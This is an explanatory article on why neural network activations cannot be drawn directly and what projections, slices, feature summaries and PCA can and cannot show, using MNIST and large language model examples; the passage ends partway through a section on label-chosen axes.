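# Seeing high-dimensional neural network representations: why they cannot be drawn directly, and what projections, slices and feature summaries show

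## What is high-dimensional in a neural network, and why it cannot be drawn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which engineers set by training the network on examples. It takes in a list of numbers, puts the list through a series of steps, called layers, and returns another list of numbers. Programs that recognise photographs and programs that write text both work this way. Researchers who want to know how a particular network does its job often try to plot the lists that pass through it, but these lists contain from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a page has only two axes. Visualization in this field therefore relies mostly on indirect methods.

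### One image and one language model

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and each pixel has an intensity between 0 and 1. Writing the rows one after another gives a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. An ordered list like this is a vector, and it is also a point. If images had one pixel, each would be a point on a line; with two pixels, it would be a point in a square, and with three, a point in a cube. The blog post *Visualizing MNIST* (2014) likewise treats each digit as a point in a 784-dimensional cube. "Dimension" here means the number of independent axes, which is the length of the list.

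Each layer of the network computes a new vector from the previous one. The vector a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and each number in it comes from one unit of the layer, called a neuron. A follow-up post, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), uses an MNIST network with a single layer of 100 neurons between input and output. Each image starts as 784 numbers, which the network turns into 100 numbers and then into ten scores, one per digit. The network's representation of its inputs is the way the activations encode them across many images.

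Most current language models use a design called the transformer, and Polo Club's *Transformer Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool, shows its steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors go through a stack of layers, and the model then predicts the next token. In the textbook version, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream.

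Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large these vectors now are. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, an internal vector of 7,168 numbers for each token, and room for 1,048,576 tokens at once. One token passing through all the layers therefore produces 93 × 7,168 = 666,624 numbers, and a full input produces about 7.5 billion at each layer. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the exact vocabulary as 163,840 tokens, based on the model's configuration file. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that K3's layers also draw on earlier layers' residual streams, with weights that the model computes as it runs, so "each layer adds its result" is only roughly right for K3.

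According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the newer K3.1 Pro led the models with downloadable weights on 3 December 2026. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters and no new pretraining, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), so K3's sizes very probably carry over. Researchers tend to study the internals of smaller models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers seven open models, whose internal vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

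The model's output is a vector too. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, write the last step as

z = Wh

where h is the final internal vector, W is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and z holds the logits, the raw scores of all possible next tokens. A formula called softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. At K3's sizes, a matrix W of this kind has about 1.17 billion entries and produces 163,840 logits. Two things about the geometry follow. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, because the common factor cancels, so one direction in logit space has no effect at all. And since 7,168 numbers fix all 163,840 logits by a linear rule, the logits can never fill the space they nominally live in. Data often has this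 property of needing fewer coordinates than its vectors have entries (the number it does need is its intrinsic dimension).

### Drawing points and drawing functions

A picture of a neural network could show the data or a function it computes. A picture of the data shows each image or activation as a dot and needs one axis per coordinate, which means 784 axes for MNIST and 7,168 for K3's internal vectors. A picture of a function has to show the output for every input, so it needs axes for both inputs and outputs. That takes 794 axes for an MNIST digit classifier (784 inputs plus 10 outputs) and 14,336 for a step that turns one of K3's internal vectors into another.

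The cloud of dots is finite. Fifty thousand MNIST images contain 39.2 million numbers, which any laptop can hold, so the difficulty is in looking at them. *Visualizing MNIST* includes a plot of two pixels at a time, chosen by the reader. One pair puts many of the zeros at the bottom right and many of the nines at the top left. But there are 306,936 such pairs, and the post concludes that they show hardly any of the structure, because a 9 is an arrangement of dozens of pixels and a plot of one pair leaves out all the others.

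The function poses a second difficulty besides the shortage of axes. It has a value at every possible input, including those nobody has ever fed in, and someone has to compute these values before drawing them.

### A network that fits on the page

Shrink the image to two pixels with intensities x and y, and take a network with two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

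output = h₁ + h₂

The operation max(0, ·), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in real networks. When x is larger, h₁ is the difference between the two pixels and h₂ is zero. When y is larger, h₂ is the difference and h₁ is zero. The output is therefore |x − y|, the contrast between the pixels.

This network can be drawn completely, because every possible input is a point in a square. The drawing plots x across the page and y up it, and colours each point by the output. Ten values per pixel make a grid of 100 evaluations. The output is zero along the diagonal where the pixels match, and rises evenly to 1 at two opposite corners. The gaps between grid points hide no detail, because the function consists of two flat slopes that meet along that diagonal.

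The hidden layer fits on a second plot, with h₁ across and h₂ up. There the whole square has collapsed onto two line segments that meet at the origin, and every image with matching pixels lands on the origin. After the first layer, a pair of matching dark pixels and a pair of matching light ones are therefore the same point, so no later layer can separate them. This is easier to see in the plot than in the formula for the output. *Visualizing Representations* makes the general case that when a network has two or three neurons per layer, we can answer questions about it by looking at plots like these.

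Now add pixels, keeping ten values for each, and suppose a computer that runs the network a billion times a second.

| Image | Pixels | Evaluations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 2 | 100 | a ten-millionth of a second |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 10^16 | about 116 days |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 10^25 | about 317 million years |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 10^784 | 10^775 seconds |

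The method already fails at five pixels by five, which is too small for a legible digit. Coarser sampling does not fix this, because even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible 784-pixel images, or about 10^236. Text has the same problem, since K3's vocabulary allows about 10^52 different sequences of only ten tokens.

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Each added axis multiplies the volume of the space, so a fixed number of samples soon becomes too sparse to cover it.

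### Olah's argument

People usually describe the curse of dimensionality as a problem for learning, since a network sees only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs in training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote that it is also a problem for people who study networks. The space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so understanding a function over that space would seem to take an exponential amount of time. He argued that every approach to interpretability has to get around this somehow.

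Almost none of the 10^236 black-and-white images are digits. A random one looks like television static, and how a digit classifier handles static matters little. Olah himself raises the objection that it may be enough to understand the function on realistic inputs, which occupy a far smaller region called the data manifold. He says he was once quite invested in this approach, and his blog post *Visualizing MNIST* is largely an attempt to see what that region looks like.

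He replies that realistic inputs also vary in very many ways. Any object could enter the frame of a natural photograph from any side, and the result would still be a natural photograph. Each such change is another direction in which realistic images can differ.

This is an appeal to intuition, not a measurement, and it works better for photographs than for small, centred digits. But even if realistic inputs varied in just 20 independent ways, taking ten samples for each would require 10^20 evaluations, or more than 3,000 years on the imaginary computer above, and the finished table would have 20 input axes. For the objection to make a complete drawing on paper possible, inputs would have to vary in only about two independent ways.

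Olah lists three ways to deal with this problem. One is to study toy networks with few inputs, like the contrast network, which are easy to understand fully because the problem does not arise. This leaves open whether the lessons apply to large networks.

Another approach is to study a network only near one input. Saliency maps do roughly this, by marking the pixels of an image that most affect the output when they change slightly. That takes one sensitivity per pixel, or 784 numbers instead of 10^784, but the results hold only near that input. In the contrast network, raising x raises the output at x = 0.8, y = 0.2 but lowers it at x = 0.2, y = 0.8. Applying either result to the whole square would be wrong for half of it.

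Olah's preferred solution is to take the network apart. He compares the network to a compiled computer program whose source code is lost. An engineer can understand a program even though it may accept a practically unlimited range of inputs, because the code is a finite description of what happens to all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description.

An enlarged contrast network shows why this could work. It takes a full 28 × 28 image, computes the contrast for each of the 756 pairs of horizontal neighbours, and adds up the results. A table of this function at ten values per pixel would have 10^784 entries, but the sentence "it adds up the differences between horizontal neighbours" describes them all. The weights here were chosen to match that description, whereas a trained network comes without one, so researchers have to find it.

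The curse of dimensionality arises again in that work because activations are high-dimensional too. Olah's answer again comes from programming. A computer's memory also has an enormous number of possible states, and engineers cope by dividing it into variables that they can understand separately. Researchers must likewise divide activations into independently understandable pieces, or features. His easy definition of a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a car, that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. He is dissatisfied with this definition because it excludes features that humans don't understand. He prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, though he admits this is vaguer. He rejects the loosest definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature, because "car or cat" would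 then be as good a feature as "car".

Features are sometimes easy to find because operations like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Olah calls axes with this advantage a privileged basis. In the contrast network, for example, h₁ represents only whether x is larger and by how much. In real networks, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and the useful directions then involve many neurons. Researchers have built tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to search for these directions.

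How widely the argument applies depends on whether large networks break down into such parts. In the note, Olah assumes they do and offers an analogy in support. He expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. When he wrote the note, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, which makes for a much longer description, but still a finite one.

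Nearly every picture of a large network's vectors or behaviour is a projection, a slice or a feature summary. A projection gives each data point a position in one, two or three dimensions and discards the rest of its coordinates. A slice plots a function's values along a chosen line or plane inside the larger space and shows nothing about the function elsewhere. A feature summary describes one feature at a time without plotting positions, for instance by showing the inputs that activate it most strongly.

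## What a flat picture must lose

A scatter plot of Kimi K3's internal vectors reduces each token's 7,168 numbers to two. How much that matters depends on what the reader wants from the plot. Preserving true distances takes far more than two dimensions. Preserving only which points are neighbours is less demanding, but two dimensions are still too few for most patterns of neighbours. A flat plot might still work for real data, which may vary in far fewer ways than the length of its vectors suggests.

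### Random points in 4,096 dimensions

Random points in a high-dimensional space can all be nearly the same distance apart, so a high-dimensional cloud of points is unlike a 3D cloud with extra room. Suppose each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the plane, the standard deviation of the distance between two such points is about 52% of the mean distance, so some pairs nearly touch and others are far apart. In 4,096 dimensions, the number of coordinates in the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and several other commonly studied models, the standard deviation is 1.1% of the mean.

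| Dimensions | Spread of distance, relative to its mean | Cosine similarity of two random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0 ± 0.71 |
| 3 | 42% | 0 ± 0.58 |
| 100 | 7.1% | 0 ± 0.10 |
| 768 | 2.6% | 0 ± 0.036 |
| 4,096 | 1.1% | 0 ± 0.016 |
| 7,168 | 0.8% | 0 ± 0.012 |

This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. In d dimensions the sum grows in proportion to d but its random fluctuation grows only as √d, so the relative spread of the distance shrinks to about 1/√(2d). This is called distance concentration. For one of these points in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 others is about 87 away and the farthest about 94. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is likely to change which point it is.

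The vectors also have similar lengths. Nearly all of the 10,000 points are between 61 and 67 units from the origin, in a thin shell with nothing inside it. A plot of any two of their coordinates shows a round blob that is densest in the middle, so the hollow is not visible.

Angles also behave strangely in high dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 0 plus or minus 0.016, so the angle between them is typically within about a degree of 90. A page has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, while a 4,096-dimensional space has room for 4,096, and for far more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Among 50,000 random directions, probably no pair has a cosine similarity outside ±0.1. A plot that draws even three such directions as arrows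 on a page must get some of the angles between them wrong.

Activations are not random draws, so these figures are only a baseline. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared the vectors that language models compute at the last token of different prompts. The average cosine similarity was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, which suggests that Pythia's vectors share a large common component. Nielsen and colleagues also did not find concentrated distances in some of their comparisons. Still, *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) describes high-dimensional data as usually having most pairs of points at similar, fairly large distances and only a small fraction close together.

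### A thousand equidistant points

In the extreme case, all the distances are equal. Three equidistant points form a triangle, which fits on a page, but four form a tetrahedron, which needs a third dimension. In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions. If one point is at the origin, the n − 1 arrows from it to the others have equal lengths and meet at 60°. No arrow is a weighted sum of the rest, so together they span n − 1 dimensions.

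Now force 1,000 equidistant points onto a page. Call the smallest distance between two dots 1 and the largest D. Discs of diameter 1 centred on the dots do not overlap, and together they form a region at most D + 1 across. No region of that width has a larger area than a disc, so

1,000 ≤ (D + 1)²

and D is at least 30.6. Every distance in the data is the same, yet the largest on the page is at least thirty times the smallest. This holds for any layout method whatsoever. The viewer sees close pairs, distant pairs, a centre and an edge, and all of it comes from the layout.

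Cases like this are fairly common. Among 1,000 random Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, the largest distance between two points is only about a tenth greater than the smallest. On a flat page, the largest distance must again be at least thirty times the smallest.

Adding dimensions quickly eases this limit. In m dimensions the same argument gives 1,000 ≤ (D + 1)^m, so keeping the largest distance within twice the smallest (D = 2) takes at least seven dimensions. For a fixed D, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

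### Keeping distances roughly right

Few people need exact distances. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that small errors buy an enormous reduction in dimension. Their lemma says that for any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and ½, some map f into k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v, where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them and k is of order (ln n)/ε². The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, gives the standard version with its constants:

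k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The formula for k does not depend on the original number of dimensions. A random map is enough, made by multiplying every vector by a suitably scaled matrix with k rows of Gaussian random numbers. After the projection, the squared length of u − v is an average of k random terms, and it concentrates around the true value for the same reason that distances concentrate. The chance that a given pair falls outside the tolerance is at most 2 exp(−k(ε²/2 − ε³/3)/2). With the k given by the formula, these chances add up to less than 1 over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so at least one matrix must keep every pair within the tolerance.

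For 10,000 points, the formula gives 7,894 dimensions at ε = 10% and 442 at 50%. The tolerance applies to squared distances, so 10% means errors of about 5% in the distances themselves, while at 50% a distance may shrink by 29% or grow by 22%. K3's vectors have 7,168 dimensions, so the formula gives no reduction for them at 10%. Even at 50%, a loose tolerance, it gives far more than the two dimensions of a flat picture. A random projection straight to two dimensions multiplies each distance by a random factor with a relative spread of 52%, the same relative spread as the distances between random points in the plane.

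The formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, and Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, showed that for the worst data no map can use many fewer. For nearly every useful ε, some sets of n points need at least order ln(ε²n)/ε² dimensions to keep distances within the tolerance, whether the map is linear or nonlinear. To prove this by counting, they construct a vast family of point sets, each with a different message encoded in its inner products. A map that keeps distances within the tolerance also keeps the inner products accurate enough to decode the message. With too few dimensions, there are fewer distinguishable layouts than messages, so no map can keep distances within the tolerance for every set in the family.

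*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closed the remaining gap, using a construction that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found. For n points in d dimensions, the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε², and a linear map achieves this.

These results concern the worst case. The lower bound rules out a method that guarantees reasonably accurate distances on a page for every dataset. Some datasets can still be drawn without error, such as 10,000 points that lie on a flat sheet inside 4,096-dimensional space.

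### Keeping only the neighbours

Users of t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods that arrange points by their neighbours, may not need a picture to preserve distances. They want points to be close in the picture only if they are close in the data. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions this takes in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*.

The analysis starts with a graph that links every pair of neighbouring points. A layout "α-preserves" the graph if there is some radius r such that all neighbours are less than r apart and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a viewer can recover the whole graph by linking every two dots closer than r. A smaller α allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours. The definition places no other conditions on the distances, so it is much weaker than the requirement in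 the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

It turns out to need about as many dimensions. For n of at least 82, all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the possible graphs on n points need a dimension of at least

(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α))

and some space of dimension log₂ n, rounded up, is always enough. The proof relies on two facts about nearly all graphs. Any two points are either linked or have a neighbour in common, so the whole layout is less than 2r across. Yet no group in which everyone is linked to everyone has more than about 2√n members, or 200 for 10,000 points. With α = 1, any dots that fit in one ball of radius r/2 must all be neighbours, so covering the layout takes at least 10,000/200 = 50 balls. Needing many small balls to cover a small region is a sign of high dimension.

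For 10,000 points and α = 1, the formula gives 1.9, which does not rule out a flat page. The formula is even weaker than this suggests because it uses doubling dimension, which is based on how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. Covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half the radius, more than 2², so a page has doubling dimension 3. The formula therefore cannot rule out a page until it exceeds 3, which takes about a million points.

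The result is weak because its constants must work for every kind of space. In the plane, nine discs of radius r/2 can cover any region 2r across, far fewer than the required fifty, so nearly all of these graphs fail on a page. Snoeck and colleagues also prove a much stronger result for ordinary Euclidean space. With α = 1, nearly all graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points.

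A more serious objection is that "nearly all graphs" counts every possible pattern of links equally, and in a typical pattern half of all pairs are linked. With 10,000 points, each would have about 5,000 neighbours, whereas someone making a neighbour map might use 15. If every point has the same small number of links, the theorem still requires a dimension of order log n/log log n for n points, but the explicit bound is only about 1.5 for 10,000 points with ten links each. The Euclidean requirement also falls, from order n to at most order k² log n for k links per point.

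Even sparse graphs can be impossible to draw faithfully on a page. One example is a star, a central point whose neighbours are not neighbours of each other. With α = 1, the neighbours must all be less than r from the centre and at least r from one another, so any two must be more than 60° apart as seen from the centre. Only five neighbours can fit on a page this way, while thousands can fit in 4,096 dimensions, all perpendicular to each other.

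Other graphs are easy to draw flat. A path can be drawn as a line of dots, a cycle as a ring, and a clique, in which every point is linked to every other, as a single dot. If the points form fully linked clusters and α is at most 1, the number of dimensions needed falls from the logarithm of the number of points, n, to the logarithm of the number of clusters. If the picture must also leave a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours (α above 1), it again needs on the order of log n dimensions, however distinct the clusters are.

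Real data seem to contain both kinds of structure. The evidence for the hard kind is hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Nielsen and colleagues count a point as a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, and they found that ordinary distance comparisons between language models' internal vectors generally produce hubs. A flat picture cannot preserve all of a hub's neighbour relations. Six wedges of 60° cover the page around any dot. In each wedge, only the ten dots closest to the central dot can have it among their ten nearest neighbours, because any dot farther out is nearer to those ten than to the central dot. At most 60 dots can therefore have the central dot among their ten nearest neighbours, so a hub with 100 such relations must lose at least 40 of them.

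Hubs are more common with some distance measures than with others. *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2024) studied the neighbour graphs that search engines build over large collections of vectors. With Euclidean distance, searches passed through a few well-connected points increasingly often as the dimension rose. The paper found no dramatic effect with cosine distance, even at 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions.

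The problem may be easier when the data lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Snoeck and colleagues leave that case open, along with the practical question of what fraction of the neighbourhoods a flat picture could preserve if it didn't have to preserve them all.

### Intrinsic dimension

A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still 2, because you can locate any point on the sheet with two numbers. The manifold hypothesis is that many real datasets lie on or near a surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension is far lower than the number of coordinates in their vectors.

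Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. In the popular TwoNN method, which *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sets out step by step, they find each point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the data fill d dimensions evenly at that scale, the share of points with a ratio above μ is

μ^(−d)

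On a flat sheet, a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions, about one in a million do. Plotting minus the natural logarithm of the share of points whose distance ratio exceeds μ against ln μ gives a straight line whose slope estimates the dimension d. The method uses distance concentration, since ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension.

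Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 numbers. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, studied six larger models and also found values orders of magnitude below the vector length. On ordinary text the estimates peaked in the middle layers, and longer inputs tended to give higher values. These low estimates support the manifold hypothesis, but 20 dimensions are still far more than the two a page can show.

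The estimates also deserve some suspicion. Schulte and Rügamer show that the standard methods fall well short of the true value when it is high. They also prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in a network whose layers stretch distances by at most a bounded factor, as nearly all common layers do. Measured values rise through the early layers all the same, so whatever they track, it is not the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer think the estimates mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. (Taken literally, the definition gives language models an intrinsic dimension of zero, since a finite vocabulary allows only isolated points.)

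Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the choice of data. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B's vectors at the final word of 10,000 passages ending in nouns and 10,000 ending in prepositions. The estimate was higher for nouns, but the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition passages in about 43. When both sets used 25 final words, with 400 passages per word, the estimate was higher for prepositions.

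Their explanation is that passages ending in the same word form a cluster. With 400 passages per word, a point's 128 nearest neighbours stay inside its cluster, so an estimate based on them measures how one word varies with context. With four passages per word, most of those neighbours end in other words, so the estimate measures variation across the vocabulary. A figure like 20 therefore describes one dataset at one scale, and the true number may well be higher.

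Even a representation that is truly two-dimensional may not fit on a flat page without distortion. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, since latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it, but every continuous mapping from it to a plane puts some pair of diametrically opposite points on the same spot. Cutting the sphere open avoids the overlap but separates neighbours along the cut, which is why many world maps put eastern Siberia and Alaska at opposite edges. Distances are still distorted after the cut, because even a small patch of a sphere cannot be flattened without stretching.

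A rolled-up sheet, by contrast, can be unrolled onto a page without stretching, but a linear projection, which is essentially a shadow, can put several turns of the roll on top of one another. A nonlinear method that follows the sheet can separate the turns, but it then places points on adjacent turns far apart, even though they are close in the space where the network computes. If the network's next layer produces similar outputs for those points because they are close, the unrolled picture doesn't show why.

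In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) makes a similar point with an origami crane folded from printed paper. Unfolding the crane makes the text readable but destroys the wings. He also gives an example from recordings of more than a hundred of the brain cells that help rats keep track of where they are. A linear analysis needed about six dimensions to capture most of the activity. Within those six, a nonlinear analysis found a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the torus, and they gave accurate readings of the animal's position, but a torus has to be cut before it will lie flat on a page.

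## Linear projections: PCA, chosen axes and rotating views

A linear projection places a point on an axis by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. With weights w, the position of a vector x is

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A flat plot needs two sets of weights, one for each direction on the page. The two sets are usually perpendicular and each of length 1, in which case no two points can be farther apart on the page than in the original space. Dots that are far apart on the page are therefore far apart in the original space, but dots that touch may also be far apart there, because they can differ in any direction the plot leaves out. All linear methods share these properties but differ in how they pick the weights.

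### How PCA works

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions in which the data vary most. For n vectors of d numbers each, it takes four steps.

1. Centre the data: average the vectors to get their mean m, and subtract m from each of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ. It has d rows and d columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the centred coordinates i and j.
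3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. Rank them by the stretching factor λ, called the eigenvalue.
4. Project: plot (x − m) · v₁ across the page and (x − m) · v₂ up it, where v₁ and v₂ are the two top-ranked eigenvectors, scaled to length 1.

The variance of the data along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. This is largest along the top eigenvector of C, where it equals λ₁. Each later eigenvector has the most variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the principal components. For Kimi K3's vectors, C has about 51 million entries, which a laptop can handle.

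The variance explained by a flat PCA plot is the share of the total spread that its two axes retain:

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

No other linear projection onto two axes retains more variance than PCA. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues trace two-dimensional PCA plots back to a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles. They also used PCA to plot 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components explained 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blur. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, the first two components explained 49.1%. But standard preprocessing had already reduced tens of thousands of gene measurements to 50 components, so that percentage is a share of the variance in those 50 components, not in the original measurements.

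### Groups that the top components miss

Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates. On the first, half the points lie around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The second coordinate is unrelated to the groups and has a variance of 100. The variance of the first coordinate is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, so the first principal component is the unrelated coordinate, with 100/101.04 = 99% of the variance. Along it, the points form a single hump with both groups mixed together. The second component has only 1% of the variance, but the groups are ten within-group standard deviations apart on it.

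A two-dimensional plot would still show the groups here, because it includes the first two components. If we add another unrelated coordinate with variance 100, the groups move to the third component, and the plot no longer shows them even though it explains 99.5% of the variance.

PCA also depends on the units. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would give them all a variance of 1, so none would have more influence on the result because of its scale.

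Trained networks can behave like this example. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, an easy one that follows a linear rule and a hard one that follows a highly nonlinear rule. It got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost nothing for the hard one, although the output step extracts both in the same way. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so variance partly reflects the order in which a network learned the properties and is a poor measure of how much it relies on each.

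Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about people with made-up names, one batch of names after another, and tested whether its activations recorded the order of the batches. With two batches, the top principal components of the activations explained less than 10% of the variance and did not separate early names from late ones. Yet with six batches, a linear classifier could tell names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy.

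The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that PCA is also limited because its components must be perpendicular, while the features a network encodes may overlap. The review reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives in benchmarks for detecting concepts and for steering models, though it sometimes beat sparse autoencoders at locating where a model encodes something.

### Vector length, centring and the choice of inputs

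The top component may also reflect something trivial, such as the length of the vectors. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with internal vectors of 2,560 numbers, 85 prompts about contradictions, paradoxes, open puzzles and ordinary coherent statements. The model had to classify each one. Lee recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt and ran PCA. At layer 12 the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, but its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. When Lee rescaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. The 92.2% figure is therefore not good evidence that the model ranks statements on a single scale from sense to nonsense.

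This happens when vectors point in similar directions but have different lengths, since nearly all the variance then lies along the direction they share. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the length has little direct effect on what the layer computes. This is a good reason to rescale the vectors before plotting, although a vector's length still affects how much adding a layer's output can change the vector's direction.

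A few extreme vectors can have the same effect. Language models often produce very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, especially the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values caused the first component to account for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token, the usual fix, cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

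High variance explained can then hide a large error. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, on Qwen's vectors. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. That variance was only about 1/890 of the total, so missing a third of it left 0.04% of the total unexplained.

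Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) show how much such choices matter in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They plotted activations of GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B on passages from old books. They left the first token out of many of the plots because its vector was so long that it would have hidden the structure among the rest. To compare layers, they also rescaled the vectors to length 1, because the longer vectors of later layers would otherwise dominate the plot.

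They skipped the centring step to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PCA finds directions with large values instead of large differences, so the first axis tends to point towards the mean. Schulte and Rügamer report an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 for Pythia. If the vectors have length 1, that much similarity means the first uncentred component holds at least 80% of the total squared length, and most of that share comes from what the vectors have in common.

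Averaging also changes the picture. When Ning and colleagues averaged over text passages, only differences between layers and between token positions remained, and GPT-2's positions formed a wavy curve (PCA plots often contain loops and spirals). Averaging over positions removed the wave and left differences between layers and passages. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which studies a model playing a game in rounds, also averages over games, because a plain PCA would have mixed differences between games with the differences between rounds that it examines.

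A few principal components can explain much more of the variance among averages than among the vectors that were averaged. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran PCA on just six points, each the average activation for one batch of names. The first two components explained 82% of the variance among the averages but only 1.13% of the variance among the individual activations. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among averaged vectors for hundreds of roles that a model can play. In ordinary chat replies, the role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance.

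It therefore helps to check whether a pattern remains when the data are prepared differently. One of Ning and colleagues' main findings holds with and without rescaling. In the middle layers, the outputs of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, occupy a different region from the outputs of the step that processes each token separately.

### Axes chosen with labels

Someone who already knows which groups to look for can use group labels to choose the axis. The simplest choice is the difference of means, w = m_A − m_B, which points from the average of group B to the average of group A.

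In the two-coordinate example, this axis should point straight along the informative coordinate, but with 100 points per group it usually tilts towards the unrelated one. Each group's average on the unrelated coordinate is off by about 1, so the difference between the two averages is typically off by about 1.4. The true difference on the informative coordinate is 2, so the axis tilts by about 35°. New points projected onto it form two groups with averages 1.6 apart and a spread of nearly 6, so they overlap almost completely.

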